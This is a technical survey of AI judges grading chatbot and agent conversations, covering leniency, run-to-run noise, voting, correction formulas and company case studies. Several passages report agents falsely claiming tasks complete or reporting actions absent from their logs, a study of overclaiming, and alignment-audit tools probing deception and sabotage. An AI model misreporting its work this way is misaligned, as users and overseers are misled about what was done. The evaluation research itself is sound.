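Leniency, the tendency to pass too readily, directly affects single yes-or-no verdicts and raises the pass rate. *Beyond Consensus* calls it "agreeableness bias", and larger tests have since shown how much it varies between judges.

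*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 trajectories from agents using computers, phones and websites. Three people labelled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents succeeded 43% of the time. The final column below, calculated from the recall figures, shows the success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures caught | Reported success rate |
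|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 87% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 46% | 74% |

Across all the judges, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest. Actual failures outnumbered successes by only 1.3 to 1, which explains little of the imbalance. Haiku came closest to the true success rate because it was strict, but it was less accurate than Opus or Sonnet.

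The judges did much worse on 284 hard cases, most of which the human labellers had also disagreed on. Opus caught 70% of the failures, Sonnet 46%, GPT-4o 17% and Qwen3-VL-30B under 2%. In many of these failures, the agent had declared the task complete when it wasn't. The best overall accuracy was 69.7%, which a judge could match by marking every case as a failure.

Newer models can be too strict as well as too lenient. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale for classifying responses. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but on the "near-agreement" subset, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false passes and all of GPT-5.5's were false fails.

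The prompt also affected the leniency rate, which fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. A team that adds detail to its judge prompt may therefore see the pass rate fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The amount of reasoning made no difference to leniency. Gemini's leniency might partly be self-preference, because another Google model wrote the responses.

### Long transcripts, confident endings and satisfied users

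Text in a transcript can sway a judge whether or not it reflects what happened. In conversations, the likely sources of this bias are the assistant's claim of success and the user's thanks.

Sun and colleagues tested how much judges depend on the written record by removing the agent's reasoning and descriptions of its actions, leaving only the screenshots. This changed 22.7% of verdicts, while rerunning the same judge changed 6–9%. They conclude that judges rely on the agent's account more than on the screenshots, which is why a confident false claim fools them.

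The experiment supports only the first half of that conclusion. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text, so the text helped judges more than it misled them. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Testing whether closing claims fool judges would have required removing just those claims.

In Advani's test on customer service conversations, the best judge improved slightly when the agent's last message was removed. This is the most direct evidence that a confident ending can mislead a judge. The ending is probably only part of the problem, because even without that message the judge did little better than guessing.

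The evidence on satisfied users is less direct. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of people rated conversations between agents and simulated users. Of the conversations they rated as satisfied, 57.5% had failed the task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. One deliberately worsened version of the agent's transcripts, which stopped in the middle of the task, earned no credit for success, but people rated it 4.6 out of 7, higher than any other worsened version. A check of whether the task was resolved did better. In a larger set where 40% of conversations had failed, only 20% of those the check accepted were failures.

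These results show that satisfaction is a poor substitute for success, but they don't show that a user's tone changes a judge's verdict. Testing that would require two copies of a failed conversation, one ending with warm thanks and the other with a neutral goodbye. A search found no such experiment. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* guards against this possible bias by instructing the judge not to count the simulated users' scripted closing thank-you as evidence of satisfaction.

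The effect of a transcript's length is also unclear. Sun and colleagues say that length makes judging harder, and failed runs in their data were much longer than successful ones. But long runs may also involve harder tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Im came closer to isolating it by comparing full and shortened transcripts, and found little difference. However, that judge missed most failures either way, so a better judge might be more sensitive to length. A cleaner test would add irrelevant, harmless turns to a conversation and check whether the verdict stays the same.

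## Repeated verdicts and the correction of pass rates

Leniency and the other biases shift a judge's verdicts in one direction. A judge can also err at random and grade the same conversation differently from one run to the next. Taking a vote over several runs reduces random error but not bias, which affects every run. To correct a pass rate for bias, a developer has to know how large the bias is, which usually takes human labels.

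### How often a judge contradicts itself

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. Most of these differences came from a minority of questions. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the questions, but on 28% of the questions more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. On one reasoning question, 56% differed. The share could exceed half because the judge could also declare a tie.

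This was a hard test because Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality. The answers also appeared in random order, so order bias may explain some of the changes. The judges ran at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and setting it to 0 should in theory remove chance. In practice, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still differed at 0.

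The same judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in these scores, but that share depends on how much the answers differ, and these were nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The 95% margin of error is more useful. It was about 1.2 points for a single score, so a developer who sees one 8 and one 9 can't conclude that the second answer is better.

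Newer judges differ widely in how often their verdicts change when repeated. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four of them ten times at temperature 0 on standard sets of mostly single-turn questions. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall and about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that only about one comparison in eight was unstable. Ayyagari suspects that the flips come from how cloud services group requests and round numbers, but did not test this.

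Yes-or-no verdicts on a single text seem to be steadier. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four judge models answered specific questions about 320 performance reviews and career statements, 90 times each at temperature 0. The judges repeated their own verdicts more than 99% of the time, but their reasons were much less stable. When asked whether a review had at most 200 words, they hardly ever changed their verdict, yet the most common word count appeared in only about 19% of the runs, so they were making up numbers to support a fixed answer. On a question that combined several requirements, the smallest model's agreement with itself fell to 88.6%.

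*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the results of running Jev, a scoring model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion, five times on the same set of answers. About 3% of its yes-or-no verdicts changed at least once, and all of these were close calls, with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A language model called Luna was less consistent. It gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items (87%), though with so small a sample the uncertainty range is about 78% to 92%.

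In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read the output of agents that had left a review unfinished and judged whether they admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. The same judgment comes up in support chats. Claude gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 705 of 774 cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether an agent had failed to mention a gap or denied it, which people might also find hard to decide.

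The best evidence for whole conversations is Im's customer service test, where the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) also reports very small differences when a judge scored the same multi-turn dialogues three times. However, its figures are averages for each chatbot, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions.

### Why a pass rate is steadier than its verdicts

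When verdicts change between runs, changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the pass rate. In the study of overclaiming, picking one of the eight verdicts at random for each case moved the main rates by less than one percentage point. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same models at the top in all ten runs, although some models in the middle swapped places. Small differences between models can still be uncertain. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated its model-judged scoring ten times on 200 items per task, and the resulting intervals were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

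Random flips also don't fully cancel out when passes are much more common than failures. Suppose a judge's usual verdict is a pass for 90% of conversations, and 3% of all its verdicts flip at random. Out of every 1,000 conversations, it will fail 27 that it would usually pass, and pass only 3 that it would usually fail. The flips lower the pass rate by 2.4 points, to about 87.6%, in every run. A developer who reruns the whole test may therefore get the same figure each time and wrongly conclude that random error doesn't matter. Real flips cluster on borderline conversations, so the true effect depends on how many of those the judge usually passes and how many it usually fails.

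In tests with simulated users, the conversation can vary more than the judge does. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, attributed 5.5–37.5% of the variance in model-judged scores to the judge's randomness and 40.4–80.4% to differences between repeated conversations in the same scenario. A team with a fixed budget would therefore usually learn more by running additional conversations than by grading the same ones again.

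### What voting can fix

Voting is more useful when the individual verdict matters, for example when a failed conversation goes to staff. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of being right about any conversation, and its errors are independent from run to run. With three calls, all are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five calls, it is right 94.2% of the time. The strictness setting in AspectCritic relied on this effect.

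But a judge that is right 80% of the time overall rarely has an 80% chance on every conversation. It may always get most of them right and always misread a few others:

| Share of conversations | Chance that one verdict is right | Chance that a majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 75% | 84.4% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| **All** | **80%** | **81.9%** |

Voting now adds 2 points instead of nearly 10. It lowers accuracy on conversations where the judge is wrong more often than right. If each verdict has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three has a 35.2% chance.

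The table is closer to what happens in practice. Im's judge was highly consistent but often wrong. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested voting directly with a 14-billion-parameter model that graded agents' action logs. Three votes took about three times as long as one and brought no measurable gain, since the votes were unanimous in 357 of 400 cases. One error in that study shows why a judge can be wrong every time. An agent told the user that it had also cancelled a linked subscription, but the log had no record of this. The judge checked all six steps of the log and found the procedure correct, but never compared the agent's closing message with the log.

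Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability, and recommends at least 10 runs for every comparison. That many votes makes a verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct, because the 50-vote majority can be wrong. It costs less to run the judge two or three times and have a person review the conversations where its verdicts differ.

### Panels of different models

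Judges from different companies might make different mistakes, so a vote among them could remove errors that one model repeats. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses such a panel to grade agents' reviews of software design documents. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge every criterion three times, and the median of the nine verdicts is the final one. All nine verdicts agreed on whether a criterion was satisfied in 85.8% of 39,698 cases.

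Two people graded 852 of these criteria to check the panel, and they agreed with each other 89.6% of the time. A single model verdict matched a person 89.9% of the time on average, and the panel matched the two people 92.4% and 89.7% of the time, an average of 91.1%. Errors in the human labels limit how much improvement this comparison can show. If each person was right 94.5% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree about as often as they did, and a perfect judge would match each of them only 94.5% of the time. On these assumptions, the panel's gain of about one point was about a quarter of the possible improvement, and it took nine times as many calls. The criteria were specific and came from experts' written reviews, so a panel might help more or less with looser questions about a conversation.

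The small gain suggests that models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the nine votes together carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

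The panel was right on 72.0% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if its members had erred independently. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, the panel was wrong on 9% of items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. The models might share fewer errors on clear-cut criteria, but a developer should not assume that their verdicts are independent.

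A panel's pass rate also depends on which judges are on it. Ye and colleagues found that one chatbot's score differed by 8.7 points depending on which of their three judges graded it. Averaging the judges' scores gives a figure in between, but doesn't show which judge was closest to the truth.

### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

If a developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a short calculation can remove the effect on the pass rate. The judge's passes consist of good conversations that it correctly passed and bad ones that it wrongly passed. In terms of sensitivity (the share of good conversations it passes) and specificity (the share of bad ones it fails), this gives:

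observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Take a chatbot that succeeds in 500 of 1,000 conversations, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The judge passes 475 of the good conversations and 150 of the bad ones, so it reports 62.5% instead of 50%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

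For this chatbot, the corrected pass rate is (0.625 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Whether the measured pass rate is too high or too low depends on the chatbot as well as the judge. This judge would report the correct rate for a chatbot that succeeds 86% of the time, because the judge's false passes and false fails would be equally common. It overstates the success rate of worse chatbots and understates that of better ones.

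If the judge has the same error rates on two chatbots, it ranks them correctly but understates the gap between them. A second chatbot that truly succeeds 55% of the time would have a reported pass rate of 65.75%, so a real gap of 5 points would shrink to 3.25. The order can reverse if the judge catches more of the better chatbot's failures. If the second chatbot's failures are obvious enough to raise the judge's specificity on its conversations to 0.90, its reported rate is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 56.75%. The better chatbot then appears almost 6 points worse, and grading more conversations would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

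### How many human labels the correction needs

The two error rates come from conversations that both people and the judge have graded. These conversations should be a random sample. If people grade mostly conversations that the judge failed, for example, the sample will contain too few false passes, and the judge's specificity will look higher than it is unless the developer adjusts for this.

A small sample makes the error rates uncertain, and the correction magnifies that uncertainty because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 0.65 for the judge above. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for errors in both the labelled sample and the judged one. In their simulations with 200 labels, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes almost never did,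 unless the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the case is unusually favourable. The judge passes 30% of conversations and has a specificity of 0.70, so false passes alone could explain every pass. The corrected rate is therefore 0%, and the interval is narrower because it is cut off at zero. If the same judge passed 50% of conversations, the corrected rate would be 33%, and the same formula would give a margin of about 10 points on either side with 200 labels.

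A developer with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those conversations that people passed. Another option is prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many model predictions. Its simplest form takes the judge's pass rate on all conversations and subtracts the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate in the labelled sample. If the judge passes 62.5% of all conversations, and in the sample it passes 125 of 200 where people pass 100, the estimate is 62.5 − 12.5 = 50%.

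This table compares the three methods for the chatbot with a true rate of 50%, assuming the judge also grades 10,000 unlabelled conversations. The margins come from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

| Human labels | Human labels alone | Correction with error rates | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±10.9 | ±7.9 |
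| 200 | ±6.9 | ±7.8 | ±5.6 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±5.1 | ±3.6 |

With this judge, correcting for the error rates gives a less precise estimate than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to give a more precise estimate, even with unlimited judged conversations. At 90%, the correction helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, met the condition for the correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

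Deployed chatbots often succeed more than 83% of the time. In the worked example near the beginning, people passed 90 of 100 conversations, and the judge had a specificity of 30%. If that judge then passed 95% of 1,000 new conversations, the correction would give the right pass rate, 90%, but with a margin of error of about 15 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 6 points.

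Prediction-powered inference does better in the table, but it requires the labelled sample to resemble the conversations being evaluated. Suppose half the conversations in a bank's labelled set are failures, while its real chatbot succeeds 90% of the time. The judge passes 88.5% of the real conversations. On the labelled set, its pass rate was 12.5 points too high, and subtracting those points gives 76%, which is far too low. The correction with error rates still gives 90%, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. If the bank labels a fresh random sample of its traffic, it avoids the problem and can use prediction-powered inference, which is more precise.

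### When the correction fails

The correction becomes useless as Youden's J approaches zero. Im's judge passed 98.5% of the conversations that the program passed and caught only 7.7% of those it failed, so its J was 0.06. Dividing by J turns a 1-point error in the observed rate into a 16-point error in the corrected rate. With a small labelled sample, the corrected rate can be below 0% or above 100%.

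The correction also fails when the developer uses error rates measured on another chatbot. In the reversal example, the judge's specificity was 0.70 for the weaker chatbot and 0.90 for the better one. If the developer labelled only the weaker chatbot's conversations and used the resulting error rates for both, the better one's corrected rate would be (0.5675 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 41%. It would appear 9 points worse than the weaker chatbot, compared with 6 before the correction.

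Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences this large in real data. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using shared error rates led to a confident ranking of two models in the wrong order. The data were exam questions rather than conversations, and Fiedler chose biology to illustrate a severe failure. In maths, the same judge's J values were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the difference could have been due to chance.

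Customer service data show the same problem. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had four judges grade two agents on 155 τ-bench tasks. Each judge's error rate differed between the two agents, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that τ-bench's database check ignored. Penalising the habit may have been reasonable, but the judge was then measuring something other than whether the customer's task succeeded.

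People most often compare two agents to decide whether to release a new version. Li examined 20 pairs of agent versions that fix software bugs, where running the code's tests shows whether a fix works. Three judges graded each pair. Reusing a judge's error rates from the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an upgrade that the test results could not confirm. Li also found that judges were more likely to pass a failed fix if it came from a more capable agent. If chatbots follow the same pattern, a judge's specificity will fall as the chatbot improves, because the chatbot's remaining failures are more convincing, and the judge's verdicts will overstate the improvement.

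The remedy is to have people label conversations from both versions, preferably on the same tasks. The judge's verdicts then add little. With 80 labelled tasks, they narrowed Li's interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so few tasks show a difference between them, and the judge's mistakes can hide the difference on those few.

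### Learned corrections to scores

Human labels can correct individual scores as well as averages. *MELISSA*, a workshop paper, describes a system that divides a long conversation into parts, has a model score them, and learns from human scores how to adjust the results. The system was tested on 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI system and rated by experts. The learned adjustment alone reduced the error by more than half. The cheap GPT-4o-mini with the adjustment did better than Claude 3.5 without it, which shows the value of the adjustment but is not an equal comparison of the two models.

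*MELISSA*'s explanation is that models can tell better interviews from worse ones but use the scale differently from people. If a judge scores every interview one point too high, subtracting a point fixes all the scores. An optional step in which the system audited its own scores had mixed results and often made good scores worse.

The correction formula can turn a reported pass rate of 62.5% into 50%, but it can't identify which of the 625 passes were false. A developer who needs correct individual verdicts has to improve the judge or have people check the verdicts. If the judge outputs a probability as well as a verdict, as Jev does, the developer can also use human labels to choose the cutoff between pass and fail.

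### Errors across several checks

Small error rates add up when a conversation has to pass several checks. Suppose a bank uses five checks, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of good conversations on each. If the errors are independent, a flawless conversation passes all five with probability 0.95⁵ = 77%, so the judge fails about 23% of them. With ten checks, it fails 40%. If the judge tends to make mistakes on the same conversations on every check, the figure for five checks will be closer to 5%.

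As a result, the bank's pass rate can be far below the true rate. Suppose 80% of conversations are flawless and the other 20% break one rule, which the judge detects 70% of the time. A flawless conversation passes all five checks 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of the time. A conversation that breaks a rule passes if the judge misses the violation and makes no mistake on the other four checks, which happens 0.30 × 0.95⁴ = 24.4% of the time. The reported pass rate is then 0.80 × 0.774 + 0.20 × 0.244 = 67% instead of 80%.

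If the errors are random, a majority vote of three independent verdicts on each check would cut its false-fail rate from 5% to 0.7%. The chance of at least one false fail across all five checks would drop from 23% to under 4%.

Correcting each check's pass rate separately doesn't solve the problem, because the individual pass rates don't show how often errors fall on the same conversation. Treating "passes every check" as a single verdict is simpler. People decide whether each conversation in a random sample meets all five criteria, and the developer uses their decisions to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of that verdict. In the bank's example these are 77% and 76%, and the correction recovers the true rate of 80%.

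## What deployed systems show

Companies that grade live conversations have real users with real goals, which most of the experiments lacked. But they rarely publish the human labels readers would need to correct their pass rates for the judge's mistakes.

### Goal success at Amazon

AIDA is an assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as HR policy, IT and expenses. It can also book meeting rooms and apply for leave. Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Goal*, describe how their team at Amazon grades it, using a pool of about 10,000 conversations from one 30-day period:

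1. A judge reads the conversation and decides whether each turn starts a new goal or continues the current one.
2. It marks each turn as a success or a failure and gives every failed turn one of seven causes.
3. Three models do this separately, and the label that at least two of them choose becomes the official one. If all three differ, human experts decide.
4. A goal succeeds only if all its turns do. A failed goal takes the cause of its earliest failed turn.

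Of 1,915 goals, 1,488 succeeded (77.7%). The rate was 66% for goals that took two or more turns, and the researchers conclude that complex conversations are significantly more likely to fail. The strict rule alone could produce much of that drop. If AIDA gets each turn right 81% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 81% of one-turn goals but only 0.81² = 66% of two-turn goals, even though it handles both turns equally well. Employees also rephrase their questions after a bad answer, so a failure may be why a goal took several turns. Users gave negative feedback in 2.65% of multi-turn sessions and 0.9% of single-turn sessions. This supports the researchers' conclusion without relying on the judges, although longer sessions also give users more chances to complain.

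A goal counts as failed even if the employee gets the right answer on the second attempt. Piskala and colleagues chose this rule to measure seamless service. That is reasonable to measure, but "goal success rate" is a misleading name for it. In some of the 427 failed goals, the employee presumably got what they needed in the end, but the paper doesn't report how many. The researchers mention the alternative of judging only the last turn, which would be closer to the end-state judgements described earlier. Requests that AIDA was never built to handle also count as failures.

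The rate also depends on how the judges divide a conversation into goals. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, gets a wrong answer, rephrases the question and gets the right one. AIDA has achieved none out of one if the judges treat both questions as one goal, but one out of two if they mistake the rephrased question for a new goal.

### Testing Amazon's figures

The paper treats the majority label as ground truth, although models can share the same mistakes. Human review doesn't solve this, because experts see only the cases where no two of the three judges agree. That can happen when a label has more than two options, such as the cause, but not when the judges mark a turn as a success or a failure.

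An appendix compares the panel with human reviewers, who agreed with it in about 75% of cases. They disagreed about goal boundaries or the quality of a turn in 13% of dialogues, and about causes in 17%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to unclear guidelines and expect to reduce it to below 5%. They don't give the number of dialogues compared or separate false passes from false fails. If the 13% applied to goals, and 10 points were false passes and 3 were false fails, the true success rate would be 71% instead of 78%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 85%. The sampling margin on 1,915 goals is only about 2 points, so grading more conversations would hardly reduce this uncertainty. The team also oversampled long conversations, so unless it adjusted for this, the success rate for ordinary traffic is probably higher.

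The figures for causes have a different problem. The judge prompt in the appendix uses the same codes as the results, but four of them have different meanings:

| Code | Failed goals | Cause given in the results | Meaning in the published prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | 164 | Found no relevant information | Misunderstood the question |
| E1 | 116 | Misunderstood the request | Found irrelevant documents |
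| E3 | 70 | Found the wrong information | Refused without good reason |
| E5 | 43 | System error | System error |
| E2 | 17 | Refused without good reason | Found no documents |

The other 17 failures fall under the two remaining causes, wrong routing and unsupported requests. The team may have converted the codes or used a different version of the prompt, in which case the results stand. If it did neither, the most common failure was misunderstanding the question, and improving the search would be the wrong priority.

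Recording only the earliest failure also misses later failures that have separate causes. AWS's *Agent Evaluation Metric for multi-turn conversations* instead marks turns that failed only because an earlier one did. In its example, an agent building a sales report uses "profit" instead of "revenue" in the second turn, which makes the next three turns fail. If the last turn also contained an unrelated mistake, a developer could record two causes with this method but only one with AIDA's. AWS's method requires a correct version of every turn, which real traffic doesn't include, and AWS gives no production results.

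AIDA's success rate rose from 63% to 79% in six months according to the paper's abstract, and from 64% in February to 78% in April according to its text. Piskala and colleagues plausibly credit new capabilities such as better routing and stronger models, but the comparison has no control group. Employees may have learned which questions AIDA answers well. The team also kept refining the judges' prompts, so unless it regraded the old conversations, part of the rise could come from changes in the judging. Li found that judges are more likely to pass a failure from a more capable agent, so the stronger models could also have inflated the measured rate.

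### Instacart's support chats

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, grades whole support chats with a system called LACE. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes its true-or-false criteria in five areas: understanding the query, correctness, efficiency, customer satisfaction and compliance. The team found that true-or-false verdicts were more consistent than scores from 1 to 10, matched human judgment more closely and took less work to write prompts for. This supports Husain's advice in the setting he addresses, but the post gives no figures for the comparison.

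The team prefers a debate in which one model criticises the chatbot as a demanding customer would, another defends it, and a judge reads both arguments along with the chat. How well this matched people depended on the criterion, with nearly perfect accuracy for professionalism and above 90% for criteria that require knowledge of Instacart's business. For example, a customer writes that the shopper said the customer's card was declined, and adds that they pay with a digital wallet. Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards, so a reply about the wallet would miss the problem, but a judge that didn't know this could easily pass it.

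Conciseness was the hardest criterion to align with human judgment. People disagreed about what counts as concise, and the models were often stricter than people. Instacart kept the criterion only to detect large changes and focused on improving the chatbot instead.

The accuracy figures are hard to assess because Wu doesn't say how many chats people rated. The team repeatedly compared LACE with human ratings and revised the criteria until the two matched. Unless the team then tested the final version on new chats, the figures partly reflect how well the prompts fit the chats used to write them.

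LACE's verdicts can miss faults, as one of Wu's examples shows. A customer says the shopper isn't responding to messages, and the chatbot explains how to message the shopper. When the customer asks for a representative, the chatbot offers a choice between waiting and continuing with the chatbot. The customer replies "Continue where we left off", and the chatbot repeats the same offer. LACE flagged the chat for losing context and for inefficiency, but both criteria penalise the same repeated message here. Wu acknowledges that models have trouble separating related criteria, so a total score can count one fault twice. Wu doesn't list another fault, which is that the chatbot's instructions were of little use to someone whose messages were already going unanswered.

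### eBay's shopping assistant

eBay used to score its shopping assistant's replies from 1 to 5 for "Resolution", or how well they satisfied the user's request. A friendly answer to "hey there!" could score badly because it completed no task. Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues, in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, describe the replacement. It grades each reply in the context of the earlier conversation, so it doesn't produce a verdict on the whole chat.

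The judge begins with yes-or-no checks for critical failures, such as invented facts or forgotten context. Any one of these failures makes the reply Bad, however polite its wording. If the reply passes, a model assigns the user's message to one of about 20 types of request, and a judge rates the reply Bad, Acceptable or Excellent by the standards for that type. Weaknesses in tone or structure can lower an Excellent reply to Acceptable but no further.

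Four people and the judge graded 500 cases, with extra examples of rare errors. The paper reports Fleiss' kappa for the people alone and for the people and judge combined. If the combined figure treats the judge as a fifth rater, it flatters the judge, because six of the ten possible pairs of raters are still two people. The last column estimates agreement between the judge and a person by removing those six pairs:

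| What the raters decided | People only | People and judge | Judge with a person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the user's message | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Kept track of context | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Invented facts | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Followed policy | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Met the needs of the request (three grades) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Clear structure | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

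The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the judge agreed with people much less about structure and policy than people did with each other, which the combined figures don't show. People nearly always agreed on those two criteria. On whether a reply met the needs of the request, the judge agreed with people about as well as another person did, but people often disagreed with each other. The paper's text overstates the judge's agreement with people on context and on the type of request. It gives 0.93 for both, which is the figure for agreement among people.

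Singh and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with feedback from users. Errors the judge detected were 1.63 times as common in conversations with negative feedback as in those with positive feedback. The comparison is useful because the users knew whether the assistant had helped them. But it covers only the small group who left feedback, as the researchers point out, and it doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

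### What companies can learn from imperfect verdicts

A judge can be useful to a company before anyone knows its accuracy. At eBay, routing mistakes (requests sent to the wrong component) accounted for about 15% of bad replies and half of the policy violations. Instacart's team changed how its chatbot responds when a customer wants to continue, and saw fewer repetitive exchanges. In both cases, the judge's results revealed a recurring fault that engineers could confirm by reading the conversations.

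Reading flagged conversations reveals false alarms but not the failures that the judge passed. Estimating how many failures it passed requires the same random sample of human-labeled conversations as the correction described earlier. Without those labels, a published success rate shows only how often the judge marked a conversation as successful.

None of the three companies gives a price per conversation, but Instacart's debate and AIDA's panel each use three model calls per evaluation. Piskala and colleagues suggest training a smaller, cheaper model on the panel's labels, but that model would also learn the panel's mistakes.

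### Judges in alignment audits

Safety researchers use similar judges to look for misconduct such as deception. In an alignment audit, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, a target model responds, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for running these audits, in October 2025 and used it to test 14 models on 111 scenarios. Anthropic called the results "very provisional" and recommended reading transcripts as well as tracking scores. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results would be independent of any AI company (IT Brief New Zealand, May 2026).

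According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri's judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts, and cites the messages that support each score. Bloom, a companion tool that tests one behaviour across many generated scenarios, also uses a scale from 1 to 10. Its original version, described by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) in *Bloom*, converts the scores into a rate by counting the conversations that score at least 7.

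The researchers compared two judge models' scores with their own labels for 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few transcripts, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.56 to 0.87 for Sonnet), so it is uncertain which model agrees better with the human labels. About three transcripts per behaviour are also too few to show whether a judge detects sycophancy better than sabotage. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which helps when only scores of 7 or more count.

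In a stronger test, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly separated the instructed models from the ordinary versions on nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. The test shows that Bloom's average scores can reveal a large difference, though individual scores may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether an agent actually completed a task, because the judge may not be able to tell.

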